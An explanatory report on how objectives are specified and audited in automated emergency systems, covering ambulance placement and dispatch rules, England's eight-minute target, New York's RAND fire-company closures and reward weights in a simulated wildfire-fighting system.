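# Specifying and auditing objectives for automated emergency-management systems

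## What counts as the objective of an automated emergency system?

Emergency services, weather agencies, aid organisations and the operators of dams and power grids use automated systems for urgent decisions, such as which call gets the next ambulance, which villages to warn, and when to close a flood barrier. These systems may be machine-learning models, sets of fixed rules, or optimisation programs, which search possible plans for the one with the highest score. A system's objective is what its builders made it achieve, in the form the system actually computes. That form may be a target, a weighted sum, a ranking, a threshold that triggers an action, or a reward.

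A system's objective is what it actually computes, which may differ from the purpose of the service that uses it. For example, an ambulance service may exist to save lives, but if the software that positions its crews counts only the calls reached within eight minutes, that count is the software's objective.

Definitions of artificial intelligence often leave out simpler systems. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, excludes fixed if-then rules unless they are combined with some learning or reasoning. This distinction makes little difference to questions about objectives, because a rule that closes a barrier at three metres can be wrong in the same way as a learned model.

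### Six kinds of system

| System | What it decides | A typical objective |
|---|---|---|
| Call triage | How urgent a call is, and which queue it joins | Sort calls into priority classes by a risk score |
| Dispatch and positioning | Which crew goes, and where free crews wait | Reach the largest share of urgent calls within a set time |
| Warnings | Whether, when and to whom an alert goes out | Alert an area once the forecast probability of danger passes a threshold |
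| Sharing of relief | Who gets food, cash, vaccines or beds | Serve the places with the highest need score at the lowest cost |
| Control of infrastructure | When a gate closes, a dam releases water or a grid cuts customers off | Keep a water level or a grid's frequency within limits |
| Automatic payouts | When disaster money goes to a government, agency or household | Pay a fixed sum once rainfall, wind speed or a forecast passes a trigger value |

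Some of these decisions are much easier to correct than others. A dispatcher can redirect an ambulance a minute after sending it, but operators cannot take back water they have released from a dam. The decisions also differ in how often they occur. A city's dispatch software makes enough choices in a year for its average performance to be informative, while a flood barrier may close so rarely that its operators have almost no record to judge it by.

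### Advice, defaults and action without a person

How much power a system has depends on what happens when nobody reacts to its output. If it gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts. If it sets a default, its choice goes ahead unless a person overrides it. If it acts without a person, staff find out afterwards. SAPEA calls these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop, which are the usual engineering names.

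Power grids, for example, use relays that act without a person. When the frequency of the current falls too far, the relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds, because a slower response could black out the whole grid.

A single control room can use systems with different degrees of autonomy. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that in Snohomish County, Washington, a virtual assistant named Ava answers the non-emergency line by itself and has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024. It passes real emergencies to a human dispatcher, and callers can ask for a person. The county is also piloting a tool named Cora, which takes notes during emergency calls and offers reference points that the dispatcher may use or ignore. Ava still has to judge whether a call to the non-emergency line is actually an emergency, and a wrong judgment could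 lead to a death.

Advice and defaults are less distinct in practice than their names suggest, because a dispatcher with ten seconds and no other information will probably take whatever the screen recommends. According to research on human control reported by SAPEA, a person's approval preserves their authority only if they can understand and question the recommendation. The same review found no evidence yet on which level of control suits which task in crisis management. For now, the choice is mostly a matter of judgement, though in Europe it also depends partly on the AI Act, which lists emergency dispatch and triage among its high-risk uses.

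### How far adoption has gone

In American emergency call centres, newer AI tools mostly do routine work. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reported in December on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought AI should start with call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. The 42% includes centres that are still comparing products, so the share using AI daily is presumably lower. Intrado (2026) reported in June that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, but that figure counts people rather than centres, and Intrado has an interest in the result because it sells 911 technology.

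CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a communications centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, where an AI assistant processes up to 40% of calls to the administrative line. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office put an AI service on its non-emergency line in March 2026. That line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. People still make the decisions on emergency lines. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the police chief Ramos describes a model that has hardly changed since the 1980s, in which a person answers, types in the details, sets the priority and sends an officer.

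Intrado goes further and asserts that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorisation. That is consistent with what Ramos describes of AI in American call centres, but it would be a poor description of emergency automation in general, where relays and payout triggers have long acted without human approval.

There is much less evidence about results than about use. Shams reviewed 27 articles and reports in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found that most of the work was conceptual or limited to simulations and demonstrations. This small narrative review by a doctoral student would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with SAPEA's failure to find evidence on levels of control.

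### Five places where an objective sits

The objective of an automated emergency system is rarely set out in one document. It is spread across the stated mission, the metric, the weights, the thresholds, and the exemptions, which are the cases the metric does not count. A hypothetical ambulance service shows how these parts fit together.

Tarnside Ambulance covers a town and a long rural valley. In an average week it takes 100 top-priority calls at night, 90 from the town and 10 from the valley. Its regular crews reach 72 of the town calls within eight minutes. They reach none of the valley calls in that time, and those patients wait about 25 minutes. The service also has one spare night crew, and software chooses where that crew waits.

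Tarnside's mission is to save lives and relieve suffering throughout the district. The software doesn't compute this, but the mission is still useful because without it nobody could say that the rest of the objective was wrong.

The health ministry's metric is the share of top-priority calls that a crew reaches within eight minutes, and its target is 80%. Posting a spare crew in the town brings nine more calls within the limit, for a share of 81%. Posting it in the valley brings six more, for 78%. So the software keeps the crew in the town, and Tarnside meets its target. But without the spare crew, the nine town patients would have waited nine or ten minutes, and the six valley patients 25. Which post saves more lives depends on how fast the chance of survival falls with each minute, which the metric doesn't measure.

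Response time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. Proxies are common in emergency management because the outcome is usually slow to appear or hard to observe. SAPEA notes, for example, that satellite images show how far a flood extends but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

Next come the weights. Tarnside's software also considers less urgent calls and the cost of driving, and it adds everything into one weekly score:

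score = U + 0.2 L − 0.01 K

U is the number of top-priority calls reached within eight minutes, L is the number of less urgent calls reached within forty, and K is the number of kilometres that crews drive without a patient. Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate, which is how much of one goal the system gives up for one unit of another. Here, one urgent call reached in time counts as much as five less urgent ones, or 100 kilometres of empty driving. Somebody may have chosen those rates after long thought, or an engineer may have picked them to make the three terms similar in size.

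Under these weights, the system will never post the spare crew in the valley, although nobody at Tarnside decided that it shouldn't. Posting the crew there adds 60 kilometres of travel a night, or 420 a week, which takes 4.2 points off the score. The town post earns nine points. Leaving the less urgent calls aside, the valley post would have to bring more than 13 urgent calls a week inside eight minutes to score higher, and the valley produces only ten.

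This complicates SAPEA's advice that people should not refer morally difficult trade-offs to an AI tool. When a system uses a weighted sum to place crews, whoever set the weights has already made the trade-off, knowingly or not.

Changing how a formula selects and combines its inputs can reverse much of a ranking. SAPEA describes a comparison of two ways to score the social vulnerability of communes in Burkina Faso from the same datasets. One was INFORM, an index that combines indicators according to theory, and the other was a statistical method that derives the relationships from the data. Many of the communes that ranked most vulnerable on one ranked least vulnerable on the other. Vulnerability has no direct measurement that could show which was right, so an aid agency that adopts either score is choosing who counts as needy.

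Tarnside's board could protect the valley with a constraint, a condition that the system may not violate however much it would gain on other goals. For instance, the board might require that a crew always waits within 15 minutes of every village. The spare crew would then go to the valley regardless of the score. Constraints also involve trade-offs (here, nine town calls would miss the eight-minute limit), and they need a further rule for times when every crew is busy and no plan can satisfy them.

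If Tarnside replaced its program with one that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), the formula would become a reward function. It would score the outcome of each simulated night, and the learning process would adjust the placement of crews to raise that score. The formula's flaws would carry over, and they might be harder to spot because no engineer would have written the resulting placement rules.

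Thresholds determine which calls the formula counts. Tarnside's triage software gives each call a risk score from 0 to 100, and calls at 30 or above go into the top class. Suppose a manager raises the cut-off to 40, and five calls that crews reached late drop into a lower class. The reported share of calls reached on time rises from 81 of 100 to 81 of 95, or 85%, although no ambulance arrives sooner. If some of those five patients were gravely ill, the change has also caused under-triage, the assignment of a lower priority than a case's severity requires.

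Finally, suppose the ministry lets services exclude addresses more than 20 kilometres from a station, on the reasonable ground that nobody can reach them in eight minutes. With the cut-off back at 30, Tarnside reports 81 of 90, or 90%. If the software supplier copies this exemption into the score, a crew in the valley no longer adds to the score by reaching urgent calls there. An exemption for declared disasters is similarly reasonable and similarly dangerous, because it removes from the count the nights when the most people need help.

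Tarnside publishes a figure of 90%, while ten patients a week wait 25 minutes. No one has lied, and each person involved could defend their own part: the board wrote the mission, the ministry wrote the metric and its exemptions, an engineer at the supplier set the weights, and a manager controls the cut-off. Finding the gap takes an audit, a systematic check of whether the objective, as the system computes it, and the results it produces match what the service is for. SAPEA says people must keep monitoring whether the goals an AI system pursues still match the intention. At Tarnside the most useful check would be a disaggregated audit, which looks at outcomes separately for each place or group and would show 90% for the town and zero for the valley.

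### Specification failure and its neighbours

Harm at Tarnside can come from several sources, and only one of them is the objective. A specification failure is harm caused by a system that did what its objective said, because the objective did not say what its owners meant. Compare five bad nights:

- Specification failure: the software keeps the spare crew in the town, as its score requires, and a valley patient in cardiac arrest waits 25 minutes.
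- Bad data: the address file puts a farm in the wrong parish, and the crew drives to the wrong end of the valley.
- A wrong forecast: the demand model predicts a quiet night, so two crews go off shift an hour before a coach crash.
- A software fault: the program freezes, and new calls stop appearing on the dispatchers' screens.
- Operator error: a dispatcher closes the wrong incident, and nobody goes.

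As a rough test, the objective is at fault if the harm would still have happened that night with accurate data, a correct forecast, working code and no staff errors.

Real incidents are often harder to classify, partly because the objective determines how much damage the other errors do. Suppose a road sensor goes silent in a storm and the software treats the silence as "no incident". The data are bad, but somebody also specified, or forgot to specify, what the system should do when data are missing. Forecasts raise the same difficulty. SAPEA notes that crises are rare by definition, that training data may contain few of them, and that current models can be overconfident when conditions differ from the past. A missed flood then looks like a wrong forecast. But if the model's builders tuned it for average accuracy over ordinary years, they gave the extreme case almost no weight, and the miss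 was partly a failure of specification.

Operators' incentives also affect the objective that a system serves in practice. A dispatcher who knows that her centre will miss its target may close an incident early or choose the lower priority in a doubtful case. An inquiry could correctly record this as human error, but the record would be incomplete if it left out the target that gave her the reason to do it.

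## How is saving lives turned into a dispatch rule?

Tarnside's eight-minute count does not reflect how a patient's chance of survival falls as the wait grows. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have mostly used three objectives for placing ambulances, and only one of them includes survival.

### Three ways to score a plan

Suppose place i produces dᵢ urgent calls a year and the nearest crew takes tᵢ minutes to get there. The sums below run over all places in a district.

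- Coverage: maximise Σ dᵢ · [tᵢ ≤ T], where T is the time standard, and the bracket equals 1 if the crew arrives within the standard and 0 if it doesn't.
- Average response time: minimise Σ dᵢtᵢ / Σ dᵢ.
- Expected survivors: maximise Σ dᵢ · s(tᵢ), where s is a survival function, a curve that gives the probability that a patient survives as a function of response time.

The objectives assign different values to a minute saved. Under coverage, a minute saved counts only if it brings the response within the time standard. Under average response time, every minute saved counts equally, whether it shortens a wait from three minutes to two or from 30 to 29. Under expected survivors, the value depends on the survival curve, and for cardiac arrest, cutting a minute from a short wait adds far more expected survivors than cutting one from a long wait.

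Coverage is popular because the public understands it and standard software solves it easily. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, argue that it is the wrong tool for placing ambulances. In their example, location A has 10 calls, location B has one, and the two are 18 minutes apart. With a nine-minute standard, a station exactly halfway covers all 11 calls, so maximizing coverage puts the station there, and would do so however many calls came from A. If a patient who waits t minutes survives with probability exp(−t), the expected number of survivors with the halfway station is 11 × exp(−9), or about 0.001, because everyone waits nine minutes. A station at A covers only ten calls, but the expected number of survivors is about ten.

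Erkut and colleagues themselves call this example pathological. Under exp(−t), 63% of patients die if the crew takes a single minute. A curve from real patients gives a smaller error. One that they reproduce comes from cardiac arrests in several municipalities in Ontario, and it counts a patient as a survivor if he or she leaves hospital alive:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.679 + 0.262t))

This gives a 34% chance of survival for an immediate response, 15% at four minutes, 6% at eight and less than 4% at ten. Using it in the same example changes the result as follows.

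| Station | Calls within 9 minutes | Average response | Survivors under exp(−t) | Survivors under the Ontario curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 11 | 9 minutes | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| At A | 10 | 1.6 minutes | 10 | 3.4 |

The halfway station is still worse, but by a factor of about seven, where the artificial curve made it more than 7,000.

The Ontario curve also helps with the choice that Tarnside's metric left open. Suppose, unrealistically, that all the affected calls are cardiac arrests, that the spare crew reaches its patients in seven minutes wherever it is stationed, and that nobody else's wait changes. In the town, the crew cuts nine waits a week from about nine and a half minutes to seven. This raises each patient's chance of survival from 4.0% to 7.5%, giving 0.31 extra survivors a week. In the valley, it cuts six waits a week from 25 minutes to seven. This raises each patient's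 chance from under 0.1% to 7.5%, giving 0.45 extra survivors a week. Maximizing survival therefore means stationing the crew in the valley instead of the town, where it would stay under the coverage objective.

That answer depends on the seven minutes. If the crew could reach its patients in less than five, the survival objective would favour the town, because each town patient would then gain enough for their larger number to outweigh the gains elsewhere. A survival objective can favour remote places, but in sparsely populated areas it will often work against them, and it then conflicts with equal access.

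### What changed in Edmonton

Erkut and colleagues tested the objectives on data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 demand points and 16 possible station sites. They solved each model for every number of stations from one to 16 and scored each plan by expected survivors. In the simplest version, where an ambulance is always free and every drive time is known, the coverage plans had up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the best plan, and the plans that minimised average distance had up to 23.5% fewer.

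The average does poorly, even though it picks the right site in the two-location example, because it counts a minute added to a short wait the same as a minute cut from a long one. Suppose a change of plan cuts one cardiac arrest patient's wait from 20 minutes to 15 and lengthens another's from three minutes to seven. The average wait falls by half a minute, but on the Ontario curve the first patient's chance of survival rises by less than one percentage point and the second's falls by 11.

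Under the coverage model, going from eight stations to nine reduced expected survivors, because the model used the extra station to bring distant calls just inside the standard. Thirteen stations covered the whole city, so the model assigned no value to a fourteenth. Its results were also less informative for planners. It estimated that a tenth station would cover 23 more calls, while the survival model estimated that the station would save 15 more lives a year.

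That last number is too high to take literally. Erkut and colleagues assumed that every urgent call follows the survival curve for cardiac arrest, so their results are better for comparing plans than for counting lives. They also report that the best sites stayed the same under three survival curves, but this amounts to a test of only two, because one curve was another divided by two. Halving a curve halves every plan's score and can't change their order.

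The survival objective's advantage shrank as the models became more realistic. When travel times varied at random, the survival objective improved on coverage by 0.9% on average and by 5.3% at most. When ambulances could be busy but travel times were fixed, the average gain was 0.6%, and some survival plans did slightly worse than the coverage plans, which can happen because the solving method doesn't always find the best plan. When the models included both kinds of uncertainty, the two objectives tied in 51 of 126 cases, survival did better in 43, and coverage did better in 32.

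When drive times are uncertain, a crew is very likely to reach a place five minutes away within nine minutes and somewhat likely to reach one eight minutes away, and it still has a chance of reaching one 11 minutes away. The probability of meeting the standard therefore falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. So most of the harm in Edmonton came from assuming certainty about which calls a crew would reach in time, and less from counting those calls. Plans from a method for minimising average response time, however, were still 6.5% worse on average than the survival plans, even with both kinds of uncertainty included. Erkut and colleagues note that the method may not have found the true minimum.

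For a service that already uses a realistic coverage model, switching to a survival objective may change little about where crews wait. It would still let the service make comparisons that coverage does not allow, such as between a new station and a campaign to teach bystanders CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths), because the effects of both can be measured in expected survivors.

### Patients whose hearts have not stopped

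The case for a survival objective is strongest for cardiac arrest because researchers have measured how survival falls as treatment is delayed. One study took place in casinos, where security cameras recorded the moment of collapse and guards had training in CPR and defibrillation. Of the patients who received a shock within three minutes, 74% survived, compared with 49% of those who received it later. Erkut and colleagues consider this perhaps the most convincing evidence that speed matters, since researchers in most other studies have to guess when the patient collapsed.

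Erkut and colleagues found almost nothing comparable for other conditions, which make up most of an ambulance service's work. Calgary's ambulance service answered 14,152 top-priority calls in 2004, and only 17% of them were for cardiac arrest, chest pain or other heart problems. Erkut and colleagues had no survival curve for any of the next ten categories, which include breathing problems, traffic accidents and seizures, but they say one can safely argue that the chance of recovery in these cases falls gradually with time.

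Except for cardiac arrest, studies often find no significant link between response time and survival. Blackwell and Kaufman's study of an urban ambulance system, cited in the Edmonton paper, found little evidence that a tighter standard would save more people unless it was as short as five minutes. Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026) write in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* that the relationship between response time and outcome is still not well known for many types of emergency. They add that for some types, the crew's capabilities matter more than its arrival time. A basic crew 10 minutes away may be better or worse than an advanced crew 20 minutes away, depending on what is wrong with the patient.

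A study that finds no significant link between response time and survival hasn't shown that there is none. Even for cardiac arrest, the Ontario curve implies that cutting a response from eight minutes to seven raises survival by only 1.6 percentage points. A study would need roughly 3,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Crews may also drive fastest to the patients who are most likely to die, which would hide some of the benefit of speed. These are reasons to doubt a null result, but they don't supply the missing curve, and an objective still needs a curve relating response time to survival.

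With several types of call, the survival objective becomes a sum over types as well as places, and each type k has its own curve sₖ. If the service assumes, based on the evidence, that sₖ is flat, the expected number of survivors of that type is the same wherever the crews wait, so those patients don't affect where ambulances are placed. The software would place every ambulance to serve cardiac arrests and a few similar emergencies. Because an old man with a broken hip is unlikely to die from waiting, he could lie on the floor for three hours without lowering the score.

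The alternative in the Edmonton study was to apply the cardiac arrest curve to every caller, which exaggerates the value of speed for most of them. Neither assumption is acceptable by itself, so a service that adopts a survival objective probably also needs a limit on how long anyone may wait, or terms for pain and lasting disability. Somebody has to choose those limits or weights on grounds other than survival data.

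### When a second ambulance is worth sending

A service must also decide which crew answers each call. The simplest rule sends the closest free ambulance, which is good for the current patient but doesn't account for the next one. Guigues and colleagues review several alternatives, including one that Andersson and Värbrand published in 2007. It gives each zone a preparedness score, which is higher when free ambulances are near and lower when the zone produces many calls. The closest crew still goes to every top-priority call. For less urgent calls, the rule considers all the ambulances within a time limit and sends the one whose departure keeps the lowest zone score as high as possible. The score is calculated from distance and demand, without data on patients' outcomes, so it is a proxy for future response time, which is itself a proxy for survival.

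A newer rule includes the risk to the patient directly. Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026), in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, worked with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department on a system called IDEAL, which decides whether to send a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest by a different route. A second ambulance protects the patient against a traffic jam on the first one's route, but while it drives it can't go to anyone else. IDEAL sends it when

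δ > C / λ

δ is the most time the second ambulance could plausibly save across a set of traffic scenarios that a model has learned from past trips. C is the penalty for tying up a second ambulance, measured on the same scale as the patient's risk. λ is the slope of the risk curve at the first ambulance's expected arrival time, or how much the patient's risk of death rises with each further minute. Multiplying both sides of δ > C/λ by λ gives λδ > C, which means the possible reduction in risk exceeds the penalty.

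Suppose a dispatch centre judges that sending a second ambulance causes 0.01 deaths elsewhere, or one death for every hundred dispatches. On the Ontario curve, if a patient's first ambulance is expected in eight minutes, their chance of survival falls by about 1.45 percentage points with each further minute. To justify sending it, the second ambulance would have to save at least 0.01 / 0.0145 minutes, or about 41 seconds. The curve is steeper for a patient expected to wait three minutes, so the threshold falls to 15 seconds. For a patient expected to wait 15 minutes, the curve is nearly flat and the threshold rises to almost four minutes.

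The rule is thus least likely to help the patients who wait longest. This is partly because the formula treats the curve as a straight line. Saving several minutes would move the distant patient back to a steeper part of the curve, so using the curve itself lowers the threshold from 234 seconds to 163.

The rule is also biased in the other direction. It compares δ, the largest plausible saving, with a cost C that the service incurs every time it sends a second ambulance. A centre that used its best estimate of C would therefore send second ambulances more often than their average benefit justified.

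The height of the survival curve affects the threshold, though it didn't affect where stations should go in Edmonton. If the true curve is half as high, λ halves and the threshold doubles. Published curves differ in height. The model that Lin and colleagues quote gives 49% survival for immediate resuscitation and 22% after four minutes, while the Ontario curve gives 34% and 15%.

To test IDEAL, Lin and colleagues replayed 1,160 cardiac arrests from part of Hong Kong Island, simulating the drives with live traffic estimates from Google. When each depot served its own fixed district, ambulances arrived an average of 60 seconds later than by the best simulated route. Sending one ambulance from whichever depot Google predicted to be faster cut that delay to 5.2 seconds. IDEAL cut it to 2.5 seconds while sending 50% more ambulances, and in the worst 5% of cases it cut the average delay from 80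 seconds to 43.

Most of the average improvement therefore came from abandoning fixed districts, which requires no extra ambulances. On the Ontario curve at eight minutes, the further 2.7 seconds would save about one more person for every 1,500 cardiac arrests, and would require 750 extra dispatches. This estimate is rough, and it is least reliable for the rare long delays that IDEAL is best at preventing. Still, it suggests that C would have to be very small for the rule to do more good than harm at that level of use. Lin and colleagues explain how a service could calculate a threshold from C and λ, but their experiments tested a range of thresholds without estimating C. A service that adopted the rule would have to work out for itself how many people elsewhere a missing ambulance puts at risk, both on quiet nights and on nights when there are more calls than crews.

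### England's eight-minute target

Erkut and colleagues report that the British standard at the time of the Edmonton study was to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes, regardless of location. A second standard was to reach 95% within 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 minutes in rural ones. In England, the government rated ambulance services on the share of life-threatening calls they reached within eight minutes. This was a coverage objective, and the services being rated also recorded the times.

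Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that recorded response times bunched just below the eight-minute target. Traffic wouldn't cause this bunching. Crews might hurry when they are about to miss the target, but that should spread the gains over several minutes. The sharp drop in the number of recorded responses at exactly eight minutes suggests that some staff were adjusting the records.

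Services could also meet the target honestly without helping the patient much. A paramedic arriving alone by car or motorcycle stopped the clock, even if the patient then waited a long time for an ambulance to take them to hospital. Dispatch software designed to maximize the recorded share of calls that met the target would have done the same, because sending a lone paramedic raised that share.

NHS England replaced the target in 2017. For the most serious calls, the new standards were an average response of seven minutes and a response within 15 minutes for nine calls in ten. For the next most urgent group, if a patient needed to go to hospital, the clock stopped only when the vehicle that would take them there arrived. Call handlers got up to four minutes to assess most calls before the clock started, so they had less reason to send a vehicle before they knew what was wrong.

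An average response time has no threshold at eight minutes, so changing a record from 8:05 to 7:55 gains a service only ten seconds on one call and there is little reason to do it. But an average gives the tenth minute the same weight as the second, which led to additional deaths in the Edmonton model. The 15-minute standard limits how far a service can neglect distant patients, though it is also a threshold and could in principle encourage the same behaviour as the old eight-minute one.

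### Fire stations in New York

Fire services have used response time as a proxy for even longer, and New York City is the most bitterly disputed case. In 1968 the city's fire department and the New York City-RAND Institute, an offshoot of the RAND Corporation, began a joint project on where to put fire companies and how many to send to an alarm. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, recall that some people were then optimistic about solving public problems with computer models.

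The project's central model estimated average travel time from a few quantities. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) lists them as a region's area, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate and the time that companies spend on each alarm. In simplified form:

r = k √(A / (C − U))

Here r is the average response time, A is the area, C is now the number of companies, U is the number that are busy, and k is a constant that depends on driving speed. The analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes and tried to equalise response times within each class. An area with faster responses than its class average could lose a company. The analysts then used a second model to choose which firehouse to close, by finding the one whose removal left average travel time lowest.

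Because of the square root, closing a company appears to matter little where companies stand close together. Consider two areas of the same size and hazard class, one with nine free companies and the other with four. If responses average three minutes in the second area, they average two in the first. Closing a company adds seven seconds to the average response in the first area and 28 in the second, so equalisation takes the company from the first. But the first area may have nine companies because it has 1,000 serious fires a year, while the second has 200. In that case, a closure adds 121 minutes of waiting a year in the first area and 93 in the second, without counting any difference in how fast fires spread.

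The New York City fire department made the first changes in November 1972, when it disbanded six of its 375 companies, moved seven others and began to send fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) reports savings of more than $5 million a year and a more equitable distribution of companies. The RAND team openly used response time as a proxy, presuming that faster responses would reduce deaths and damage "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted by Thomson, 2012, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*).

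Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists, became the project's most persistent critics. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book, trace the damage to the decision to measure response times and the availability of companies instead of deaths, injuries and destroyed homes. They also argue that the model assumed two engines went to each alarm when the standard was still three, which would make companies look free when they weren't. They say it measured response time only up to arrival at the street alarm box, although getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes. They also object that its hazard classes grouped very different neighbourhoods together, so that an area with exceptionally many fires could look overserved. They conclude that the closures fell mainly on poor, crowded, minority neighbourhoods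 and set off an epidemic of fires that destroyed much of the housing there.

The Wallaces also describe an undated memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall, one of the modellers, asked what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing past fire damage with the distance fire companies had travelled, which would have given the city a rough equivalent of a survival function. He listed serious obstacles, including that some fires burn for a long time before anyone notices them. The Wallaces treat the memo as proof that the team knew its work was unethical. It could equally show that Ignall had noticed a weakness and was trying to fix it, though by the Wallaces' account the closures went ahead without the fix.

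The argument reached the journal *Management Science* in 1980. Jan Chaiken had written an article on the spread of such models to other cities, and Rodrick and Deborah Wallace (1980) responded in *Rand-HUD Fire Models* by questioning the team's "professional responsibility and competence". Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. The two sides never agreed. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still presents the project as an example of high-impact work that others can learn from.

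Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. RAND says it validated its model in New York, and the Wallaces call the models unvalidated. Both claims may be true in different senses of "validated", because a model can predict travel times well without showing how travel time affects deaths. "Equitable" also has more than one sense, and the modellers used it to mean similar response times in areas of similar hazard.

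Accounts conflict on how much the models influenced the closures. RAND says the changes in companies were based partly on its travel-time analysis. Wallace and Wallace say the model was the only basis for the closures of 1972 and 1974. The answer affects how much blame belongs to the objective and how much to a city government that wanted to save money and might have chosen the same neighbourhoods without a formula.

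The biggest open question is how many fires the closures caused. By the Wallaces' own account, fires were already spreading through poor neighbourhoods in 1968, four years before the first closures, and landlords were abandoning buildings by 1969. The city also cut the crews of engines and ladder trucks in 1975. The timing and location of the closures fit the Wallaces' explanation, but they don't separate the effect of losing a fire company from the effects of abandonment, poverty and smaller crews.

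In 2011 the department listed 20 more companies for possible closure, again using average response time as one of its criteria. Thomson mapped these companies and six closed in 2003 against more than 21,000 serious fires, and found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Those areas had short response times because earlier officials had put companies where the fires were. Her maps don't show how much additional damage each closure would cause. To estimate that, the city would need to compare distance and damage, as Ignall had proposed some forty years earlier.

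## How are deaths weighed against property, cost and other goals?

Ignall's comparison would have shown New York how much fire damage a minute of delay causes, but not how much the city should pay to avoid it or how to weigh burned buildings against deaths. When a system has several goals, its designers have to settle such questions in its objective. They can weight the goals and add them together, convert them all into money, rank them in strict order of priority, or set limits that every plan must meet.

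These methods can give different answers to the same problem. Suppose a flood is filling a reservoir above a valley with 1,000 residents and $100 million of property, and the operators have three plans.

| Plan | Expected deaths | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $60 million |
| B | 1 | $40 million |
| C | 4 | $10 million |

If the operators divide each loss by the largest possible loss and weight the two equally, C wins easily, because its four deaths are only 0.4% of the residents. If they count each death as $12.5 million, a figure the US government has used, the totals for A, B and C are about $66 million, $53 million and $60 million, so B wins. If they rank deaths strictly above damage, A wins. If they allow at most two expected deaths and then minimise damage, B wins again, but C would win with a limit of five.

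### Equal weights in a wildfire

A weighted sum gives every plan a single number, which most optimisation programs and learning systems need, and it lets every goal influence the result. The exchange rates it sets between goals are easy to calculate, but designers don't always do so.

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained software to direct five seaplanes and five electric aircraft against simulated wildfires. Every ten simulated minutes, the software gave each aircraft a tactic, such as protecting urban areas or building a line to contain the fire. Its reward was the change in this score:

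score = 1 − 0.25 × (A/Aₘₐₓ + D/Dₘₐₓ + E/Eₘₐₓ + C/Cₘₐₓ) − X

A is the burnt area, D is the cost of the damage, E is carbon dioxide emissions and C is the number of deaths. The formula divides each by the most the region could lose. X is 1 if the fire escapes the region and 0 if it doesn't.

Each loss has a weight of a quarter, but the weights apply to shares of a regional maximum, so the maxima set the exchange rates. In a region with 10,000 residents and 5,000 hectares, one death raises its term by 1/10,000 and one burnt hectare raises its own by 1/5,000. One hectare therefore counts as much as two deaths, before adding the cost and emissions of burning it. The maxima that Çetinkaya and colleagues used for their three regions imply these rates:

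| Region | Most hectares | Most deaths | Deaths equal to one hectare | Damage equal to one death | CO₂ equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, California | 9,087 | 300,000 | 33 | €0.64 million | 0.44 tonnes |
| Pyrenees | 9,938 | 10,000 | 1.0 | €1.75 million | 236 tonnes |
| Salamis, Greece | 4,146 | 6,000 | 1.4 | €2.3 million | 119 tonnes |

The score gives a death in Palisades one-thirtieth the weight of a death in the Pyrenees, only because more people live in Palisades. The real Palisades fire of January 2025 killed 12 people. That many deaths would lower the score by 0.00001, while burning every hectare would lower it by 0.25.

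Çetinkaya and colleagues call the measure notional, and their study is a proof of concept in a simulator. The four losses tend to fall together when aircraft stop a fire early, but the exchange rates matter when the aircraft have to choose between a town and a forest. That choice can arise in this model, where burning urban land causes heavy casualties and few emissions, and burning vegetation does the reverse.

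The penalty for an escaped fire is four times the penalty for the death of every resident. A large penalty makes some sense because the simulation ends when the fire leaves the region and can't count the damage beyond it. But the software also weighs small changes in the chance of escape. Raising that chance by one percentage point lowers the average score by 0.01, the same amount as 400 deaths in the Pyrenees or 12,000 in Palisades.

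The experiment tested whether training in one region prepares the software for another. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one coordinator on Palisades, one on the Pyrenees and one on both, with 150,000 simulated fires each, and tested them on 1,000 fires per region. The Palisades coordinator contained 98.1% of fires in Palisades but only 6.2% in the much harder Pyrenees, where random tactics contained 5.5%. The Pyrenees coordinator contained 15.5% of fires in the Pyrenees and 95.5% in Palisades. The coordinator trained on both scored as well in each region as the one trained only there. In Salamis, where none of them had trained, its average score was 0.824, compared with 0.785 for the Pyrenees coordinator, 0.588 for a fixed rule and 0.381 for the Palisades coordinator.

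Varied training made the software better at raising the score in different conditions, but it couldn't correct how the score weighs deaths against other goals. A higher average score also doesn't show that fewer people died, because the averages mostly follow the share of fires contained. In Palisades, for example, a coordinator that contained 98.1% of fires averaged 0.972. Part of auditing an objective is retraining the software with other weights to see how much its choices depend on them.

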